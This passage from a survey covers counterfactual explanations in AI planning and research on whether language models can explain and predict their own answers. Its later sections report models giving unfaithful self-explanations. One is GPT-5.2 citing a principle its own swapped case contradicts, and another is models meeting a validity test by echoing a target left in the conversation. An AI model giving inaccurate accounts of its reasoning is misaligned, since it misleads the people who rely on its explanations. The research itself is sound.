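For the stranded driver, Gigante and colleagues suggest moving the driver to the depot. If each change makes one fact true or false, this takes two changes, because the driver has to stop being at the coffee shop and start being at the depot. Making it true that the driver is at the depot, while leaving the driver at the coffee shop, takes only one change and also allows a valid plan. A program that only minimized the number of changes would therefore recommend placing the driver at both locations at the same time.

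To prevent such answers, the designer can add plausibility constraints, such as that nothing can be in two places at once. Gigante and colleagues also don't allow changes to the effects of actions in the cases they analyse, because the program could then make any problem easy by adding the goal to the effects of the first action.

The number of changes is also a poor guide to how simple an explanation is. When the goal may change, each change adds or removes one complete state, with a value for every fact. Suppose a user wants every plan to end with the truck back at the depot. The obvious explanation is to add "the truck is at the depot" to the goal. This short condition removes half of the states that satisfied the old goal, although no plan could reach most of the removed states. The scenario with the fewest changes removes only the few that plans can end in, but a list of those states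 would be harder for the user to understand.

### Every plan, when there are no plans

A universal scenario must have at least one valid plan. Without this condition, a program could ensure that every valid plan ends at the depot by deleting the driver. No valid plans would remain, so the claim would be true, but so would the claim that every valid plan ends at the coffee shop. The existential version needs no extra condition because it already requires a valid plan.

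Gigante and colleagues' definition excludes altered problems that have no valid plans, but two of the procedures in their proofs don't check for this. The procedure for changes to the initial state accepts an altered problem if all its valid plans have the property. As written, it would accept the problem with no driver, which has none.

The procedure for changes to the goal does look for a plan, but the plan it finds may not be valid for the altered problem. Suppose a robot can go from A to D through B or through C. Its goal is to be at D, and the user wants every plan to pass through B, with at most one change to the goal. Because the robot can reach D without passing through B, the procedure removes D from the goal states. It then finds a plan for the original goal that passes through B and reports that a scenario exists. But that plan ends at D, and once D is no longer a goal state, the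 robot has no goal it can reach. A valid solution needs two changes, removing D from the goal states and adding B.

Both procedures are easy to repair. For initial states, the program also has to test whether the altered problem has a valid plan. For goals, it has to find a state that some plan with the property can reach and no plan without the property can. Neither test needs much more memory, so the paper's results about the difficulty of the problem still hold:

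| What may change | At least one plan has the property | All plans have the property |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Goal | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Preconditions of actions | PSPACE-complete | In NEXP^NP |

These results concern deciding whether a scenario exists within a given number of changes. A problem in PSPACE can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest of these. Deciding whether an ordinary planning problem has a plan is also PSPACE-complete. The proof that deciding whether a scenario exists is at least this hard uses a property that every plan has and sets the number of allowed changes to zero, so a scenario exists exactly when the original problem has a plan. In the universal case, this works only because of the condition that there must be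 a plan.

NEXP^NP is a larger class, in which a program may guess a solution of exponential size and check it with a subroutine for NP problems. Gigante and colleagues prove only that the remaining case is no harder than the hardest problems in this class, so it may be easier. They have not yet developed practical algorithms, and every known method for PSPACE-complete problems can take exponential time.

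### Another plan as the explanation

Belle (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, keeps the problem fixed and looks for the closest sequence of actions that would have reversed the outcome. Suppose a robot picks up a sturdy object and drops it, and the object doesn't break. Rapid cooling makes objects fragile, so the object would have broken if the robot had rapidly cooled it first.

Belle requires that the robot be able to carry out the alternative. Under his rule for breaking, a fragile object breaks when the robot drops it, whether or not the robot was holding it. Without the requirement, the robot could break a glass across the room by "dropping" it.

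The explanation also depends on what "closest" means. One of Belle's measures is the difference in length between two plans, counted in actions. In his example, a robot picks up a glass object, drops it and repairs it. His counterfactual leaves out the repair, so the object stays broken and the plan is one action shorter. But the object would also stay broken if the robot picked it up again instead of repairing it. That plan is as long as the original, so this measure ranks it closer, even though the second pick-up is pointless. Belle's other measure compares how many kinds of fact the actions involve, but it allows irrelevant actions on other objects, so he combines the two. The combination still allows the second pick-up, because it involves no new kind of fact. Counting every added or removed action would rank the plan that only omits the repair closer.

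Belle also covers disagreements between the agent and a user, treating the user's knowledge as the truth. Suppose the robot doesn't know that an object is glass, so it can't tell that the object will break if dropped. The user can suggest that the robot check the material first, or tell it that the object is glass. Now suppose that only metal can be cooled in a particular way, and the robot wrongly believes that a metal object isn't metal. The explanation replaces that belief and adds the cooling to the plan.

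### When the robot corrects the user

Other researchers usually let the robot correct the user, an approach they call model reconciliation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as an update to the user's model after which the robot's best plan is also best according to that model.

Suppose a rescue robot takes 12 minutes to reach a room through the south corridor. Its supervisor's map shows a 5-minute route through the north corridor and an 8-minute route through the middle one, but doesn't show that rubble blocks both. If the robot tells her only that the north corridor is blocked, she will expect it to use the middle one. If it tells her that both are blocked, she can see that the south corridor is best, and the robot can leave out every other difference between their maps. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*,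 call this a minimally complete explanation. If the robot told her only that the south corridor is clear, she would know that the plan works, but not that it is the best one.

A later explanation can undermine a minimal one. Suppose the robot explains another trip by mentioning a new opening in the east wall. The supervisor may think the robot should have gone that way on the first trip, because it never told her about the rubble behind the opening.

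The robot also has to know what the user believes. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) proposes a dialogue for cases where it doesn't. The robot offers an explanation and learns about the user's model from the response before trying again.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested these explanations in a simulated rescue. In one study, 22 students played the robot and justified their routes by correcting a teammate's outdated map. Students with no limit on information mostly marked every difference between the maps, while those told to use as little as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Many participants thought the corrections were necessary but were less sure they were sufficient, and some also compared the costs of different routes.

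In a second study, 27 people judged whether the robot's routes were the best available or merely workable. They could spend points on an explanation, and those who did usually judged correctly. The researchers reported accuracy only for people who asked for explanations, so the results don't show how much the explanations helped. Even when a route was the best one on their own map, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time. So sharing the right map is not always enough, because people may be unable or unwilling to work out the best route from it.

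### Explanations that are true of the wrong world

Most participants in the second study also said they trusted the robot more, which was reasonable because its map was correct. But if a crew had cleared the north corridor since the robot last updated its map, "I went south because rubble blocks the north corridor" would still accurately explain the robot's choice, while introducing an error into the supervisor's map, which had been correct.

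*Order Matters* (2020) requires every correction to agree with the robot's model, so the explanation is faithful to the planner's reasons but can still be false. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) assumes that the robot's model is correct, on the grounds that the robot would already have fixed any error it knew about, but adds that an explanation may lead to an error report if the model is wrong. Such a report is more likely if the robot states the fact it relied on and when it last checked it, because the supervisor can then object that the rubble is gone.

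Belle's assumption that the user is right has the opposite weakness, because the robot will accept a false correction if the supervisor's map is the outdated one. When the robot and the supervisor disagree about something the robot can check, such as whether a corridor is clear, the robot should look before either of them changes their model.

A correct explanation can still suggest a change that the person asking can't make. In one of Gigante and colleagues' examples, the user wants the truck to visit the coffee shop before the butchery, but no road leads from the coffee shop to the butchery. The proposed change is to weaken the precondition for driving so that the truck can make the trip. This correctly identifies the obstacle, but a dispatcher can't send a truck where there is no road. The restriction to actions that the person controls, which also separates possible from impossible interventions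 in a causal model, would exclude this change for the dispatcher. A town planner could use it, because she might be able to have the road built.

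## Judging the agent's own performance and abilities

When a delivery robot arrives late, its operator may want to know whether the robot can do the job, whether it chose badly or was unlucky, and whether it would have acted differently in other circumstances. An agent can ask the same questions about itself. All three are counterfactual, but each requires a different supposition. To judge its ability, the agent supposes that it tries the task. To separate a bad decision from bad luck, it supposes that it took another action in the same circumstances. To find out what it would have done in other circumstances, it supposes a different input and predicts its own behaviour.

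### Could I do it?

Philosophers have often explained ability with a counterfactual. On the conditional analysis, an agent can do something exactly when it would succeed if it tried. This looks convenient for a robot, because a world model that predicts the results of actions can also predict the results of attempts.

The conditional analysis fails when the agent can't try. Suppose a robot arm's program never sends a command to lift more than 20 kilograms, and the arm has to judge whether it can lift a 25-kilogram box. If it keeps its program among the background facts, the supposition that it tries contradicts them. It is then vacuously true that the arm would succeed if it tried, so the analysis implies that it can lift the box, or any other object, whatever its weight.

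The arm could avoid the contradiction by giving up the fact about its program, but the supposition may then remove the obstacle that makes the task impossible. A common counterexample is a person in a coma. If she tried to raise her hand, she would be awake and would succeed. This conditional isn't vacuous, but she still can't raise her hand.

An agent should check whether anything in its actual state prevents an attempt and, if not, whether the attempt would succeed. If a robot arm reports that its motors are strong enough for a lift but its program forbids it, the operator knows what to change.

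The analysis can also be too strict. J. L. Austin described a golfer who misses a short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. He tried and failed, but one miss doesn't show that he lacks the ability. The result of a single attempt depends partly on luck, so robotics researchers estimate ability from many attempts, most of them simulated.

### A robot's confidence in itself

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes factorized machine self-confidence, a method that divides a robot's confidence that it can do a task into five factors: the outcomes it expects, the quality of its planning program, the quality of its world model, how well its goals match the user's, and its past experience. The paper works out the first two in detail and discusses how one might compute the others.

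To assess the expected outcomes, the robot runs its plan many times in its world model and records the total reward of each run. Someone also has to set a standard, the lowest acceptable reward. Let G be the average amount by which runs exceed the standard, counting runs below it as zero. Let L be the average shortfall, counting runs above the standard as zero. In its simplest form, the score is

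(G − L)/(G + L),

which lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose 80 of 100 simulated deliveries finish 5 points above the standard, and in the other 20 the robot gets stuck and finishes 30 points below. G is 0.8 × 5 = 4 and L is 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the score is −0.2. If the robot counted only successes and failures, the score would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), which also uses 100 simulations per task, converts such scores into five grades from "very bad" to "very good", where −0.2 is "fair" and 0.6 is "good". The lower grade is more useful to someone who has to rescue the robot, because it reflects how bad the failures are.

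The robot's planner already computes an average reward, but Israelsen and colleagues object that an average combines gains and losses without showing their spread. In the example, the average is 2 points below the standard. The average would be the same if every delivery finished exactly 2 points below, but the score would then be −1 because the robot would never meet the standard.

In tests with invented outcomes, the score reached 1 for different distributions as long as every outcome was above the standard. A robot that always passes narrowly therefore seems as confident as one that always passes easily. Rare disasters are a more serious problem. If a robot fails on average once in a hundred deliveries, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that 100 simulated runs will include no failure and the robot will report complete confidence.

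The score also depends on the robot's own world model. If the model contains no wet floors, the robot doesn't simulate slipping on one. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) have the robot compare its observations with the model's predictions during the task and reassess itself when a statistical test shows that they differ too much. They tested this in a simulated delivery task. The comparison can reveal a false model, but only after the robot has started the task.

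These studies mostly show that the scores respond as designed, and Israelsen and colleagues admit it is hard to tell whether a self-assessment is correct. An operator can check by collecting the tasks for which the robot predicted about an 80% chance of success and counting how many succeeded. This check is impossible for a kind of task the robot has never done. *Can you do this?* (2020) describes a small humanoid robot that answers questions about its abilities before, during and after a task, but leaves simulating unfamiliar tasks to later work.

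### Bad decision or bad luck?

Suppose a delivery robot can take a ramp or a lift. The ramp always takes 6 minutes. The lift usually takes 2 minutes, but one time in twenty it jams and the trip takes 32. The average for the lift is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 32 = 3.5 minutes, so the robot chooses it, but this time the lift jams.

Regret measures how much worse an agent did than it would have done with the best alternative. Let T(a, ε) be the time that action a takes under the hidden disturbance ε, which here determines whether the lift jams. There are two ways to compare the actions:

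- **Regret beforehand** is the average of T(a, ε) minus the lowest average that any available action offers. Both averages use the probabilities the agent had when it chose.
- **Regret in hindsight** is T(a, ε*) minus the lowest time that any available action would have taken under ε*, the disturbance that actually occurred.

| Robot takes | Lift's condition | Time | Regret beforehand | Regret in hindsight |
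|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Working | 2 min | 0 | 0 |
| Lift | Jams | 32 min | 0 | 26 min |
| Ramp | Working | 6 min | 2.5 min | 4 min |
| Ramp | Would have jammed | 6 min | 2.5 min | 0 |

Taking the lift was a sound decision, although the robot lost 26 minutes by doing so today. Taking the ramp today would have resulted in zero regret in hindsight, but if the robot always took the ramp, it would lose 2.5 minutes per trip on average.

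If regret beforehand is positive, the agent had enough information to choose better and should change its planning. Hindsight regret after a sound decision gives no reason to change the planning, but it shows how much the agent would gain from better information. The robot that takes the lift has an average hindsight regret of 0.05 × 26 = 1.3 minutes per trip, which is the average time it would save if it always knew in advance whether the lift would jam. Checking the lift first is therefore worthwhile if the check is reliable and takes less than 1.3 minutes.

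The jam is also evidence about how often the lift jams. Suppose the robot's estimate of 5% came from one jam in 20 trips. It has now seen two in 21, or 9.5%, which raises the lift's average to about 4.9 minutes, still faster than the ramp. If the lift jams again on the next trip, the estimate rises to three in 22, or 13.6%, and the ramp becomes slightly better. A robot that switched whenever its hindsight regret was large would give up the lift after a single jam.

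Research on learning algorithms often uses "regret" to mean how much worse an agent did than if it had taken the best single action throughout a series. If the lift jams on five of 100 trips, the trips take 350 minutes in total by lift and 600 by ramp. A robot that always took the lift has no regret in this sense, even though it had 26 minutes of hindsight regret on each of the five trips when the lift jammed.

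Both kinds of regret can be zero for the wrong reason. An agent that considered only one action has no regret beforehand if it compares that action only with those it considered. It should repeat the comparison with a longer list of actions, using only the information it had at the time. To do this, it needs a record of its earlier probabilities, because if it uses its present beliefs, it will blame itself for not knowing about the jam. If the lift had a warning light, the robot may have been right to choose the lift but wrong not to check the light first.

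Calculating hindsight regret also requires knowing the disturbance. A robot that took the ramp may never learn whether the lift would have jammed, so it can report only that its regret is either 0 or 4 minutes. It shouldn't record the regret as 0 just because nothing went wrong on the ramp.

### Would I have acted differently?

Judging an agent's performance sometimes requires knowing why it acted. In his 1983 note, McCarthy says that an action is intentional only if it would have been different had the intentions been suitably different. Suppose a robot stops at a crossing as a pedestrian approaches. If it would have driven on had it lacked the goal of avoiding people, the stop may have been intentional. But if it stopped because its battery died, it would have stopped whatever its goals were, so the stop wasn't intentional.

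The condition fails when there is a backup, like the second rifleman in the firing squad. A robot may have stopped for the pedestrian even if a separate safety circuit would have stopped it anyway. The agent can avoid this problem by asking about a more specific event, such as whether its planner would have sent the stop command.

Unlike people, a program can test such claims about itself by starting again from the same state with one input changed and observing what it does. Researchers have used this method to check whether language models can correctly predict how they would have answered a different question.

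An early proposal, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), judges an explanation by whether it helps people predict the model's other answers. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then infers how the model would answer related questions. An explanation is precise if these inferences are correct, and general if it supports inferences about many different questions. Generality matters because an explanation such as "I weighed all the relevant factors" supports no inferences, so it can't lead to a wrong one.

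### Counterfactuals that the model itself refutes

Researchers can also ask the model for the counterfactual directly. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. Each model answers a question, rewrites the question so that its own answer would change to a given target, and then answers the rewritten version. The counterfactual is valid if the model then gives the target answer.

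In one example, a box holds 2 pounds of sweets. Someone triples the weight, adds 2 pounds and doubles the result, and Llama 3.1 70B correctly gives the final weight as 16 pounds. Asked to change the problem so that the answer would be 25, the model changes the starting weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the changed problem is 22, but the model answers 26. A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have given 25.

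On such maths problems, only 0–13% of the counterfactuals were valid, compared with 42–99% on film reviews, where the model had to reverse the sentiment. The maths figures are low partly because of poor arithmetic, since the researchers asked for answers without written working, and the rewritten problem had to lead to one exact number.

These figures come from tests in which the model saw only the rewritten question. When the earlier conversation was still visible, validity on the maths problems rose to between 17% and 86%, with Mistral Small rising from 0% to 86%. The conversation contains the target, so the model can repeat it without solving the problem. The model makes its own claim come true, like an agent that acts on a prediction about itself. A fair test therefore has to use a fresh conversation.

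### True but uninformative

A counterfactual can be valid and still explain very little. Suppose a language model judges that a house with 3,000 square feet and two bedrooms costs less than $1.5 million. Asked what would have changed its answer, it describes a house with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. It would have put that house above $1.5 million, but so would a model that used only floor area or only the number of bedrooms. The counterfactual fits almost any way of judging houses, so it doesn't show how this model judges them. If the model could truthfully say that 3,500 square feet would have been enough to change its answer, that would reveal much more.

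Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured this fault in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* with three small artificial datasets about income, house prices and heart disease. Each dataset contains every combination of two to four features. The income dataset, for example, combines 80 ages with 24 levels of education, which gives 1,920 people. The researchers asked each model about every case, so they knew where its answers changed and could find the smallest change that would reverse any given answer.

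They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3. When they simply asked for a counterfactual, o3's were always valid but changed far too much. The overshoot in this table is the average distance by which valid counterfactuals exceeded the smallest sufficient change, as a fraction of the greatest distance in the dataset.

| o3's results | Overshoot, any change | Overshoot, smallest change requested | Exactly the smallest change, any change | Exactly the smallest change, smallest requested |
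|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 0.02 | 4% | 26% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0% | 24% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0% | 18% |

When asked to make a house expensive, o3 chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases. Asking for the smallest change nearly eliminated the overshoot, but only about 40% of o3's counterfactuals were then valid. On the income data, average validity across the seven models fell from 97% to 36%. The models now usually changed too little, so a user who believed such an answer would wrongly expect a different decision.

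In a separate test, o3 always identified the closest of four cases, so an inability to measure distances doesn't explain the models' failures. Unstable answers don't explain them either. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its invalid counterfactuals remained invalid under every wording.

A more likely cause is that the models didn't try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model, the researchers found no explicit attempt at self-prediction. The model reasoned about where an outside predictor would put the boundary. Instructions to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does little to teach models this skill, because it never rewards them for predicting what they would do in a separate conversation.

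Larger models are better at writing counterfactuals that change their own answers, at least among small and medium-sized models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the share of counterfactuals that reversed the model's answer. Larger models also made a greater share of their edits to words that people had marked as important.

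Asking a model to identify its reasons before editing the text made its edits smaller and more like a person's, but less likely to reverse its answer. An explanation can therefore seem better to a reader while reflecting the model's behavior less accurately.

An agent can check its first answer by running itself on the proposed house in a fresh conversation. If its judgment changes, it can undo the changes to the house one at a time for as long as the new judgment holds. If only floor area still differs, four more runs are enough to find the threshold between 3,000 and 10,000 square feet to within 500 square feet, provided that a larger house never lowers the agent's estimate. This may not find the smallest change overall, but the agent will have tested every claim it reports.

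### Do explanations help to predict a model?

An explanation in ordinary prose can be useful even if the model can't locate the exact point where its answer changes. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of similar questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five other language models predicted the tested model's answer to the second question in a pair, initially without seeing how it had explained its answer to the first question, and then with that explanation.

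The comparison without an explanation matters because two similar questions often have the same answer anyway. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for instance, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. For the tested models' explanations, the figure ranged from 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes a similar comparison with both human readers and language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

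But 5–15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. Its explanation was that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. McCarthy's test for intentions, applied in reverse, shows that this principle can't have decided both cases, because it still applied in the second case but the action changed.

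### Do models know themselves better than others do?

A model might explain its answers well because it has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer can't get from its inputs and outputs. Or it might just be good at guessing why any model would give those answers.

Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in all five families. They achieved 35.9% of the possible improvement for the GPT-5 models, against 31.7% for the substitutes, and 35.0% against 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. The advantage was small, as the substitutes provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

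Felix Binder and colleagues found a similar advantage in 2024. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better than the second did. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another explanation, from Siyuan Song and colleagues: models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. In their own tests, they found no advantage beyond what this similarity would produce. Similarity could also account for some of the advantage in Mayne and colleagues' comparison, because the substitute explanations came only from other model families.

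Apparent self-knowledge can also come from clues in the text. For example, some models seem able to report their temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) notes that a model asked to write a "crazy" sentence usually reports a high temperature whatever the actual setting, and that another model given the same text guesses the temperature just as well.

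Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found the same weakness in tests of whether models can read their own internal activity. In one test, researchers sort sentences into two groups by a pattern in the model's activity, show the model some examples and ask it to sort new ones. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier given only the input words did at least as well as the model. When they made the groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the larger group.

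In another test, researchers add the activity pattern for a concept directly to a model's internal state and ask the model whether it notices anything, and some models say they do. Singh and colleagues added cases in which they left the internal state alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these cases as internal interference too, and they couldn't reliably tell the two apart even when the researchers offered both as possible answers. The models may have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that the test can't establish introspection, which leaves open whether the models are capable of it.

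The best evidence for privileged access comes from models with habits that nobody could guess. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models could then report those weights fairly accurately. Singh and colleagues point out that the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves, not observing their own decisions. An agent can still use stored facts to work out how it would have answered, if they are correct. Training can also improve such reports. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), earlier work found that a model needs much less data to learn to explain itself than to explain another model.
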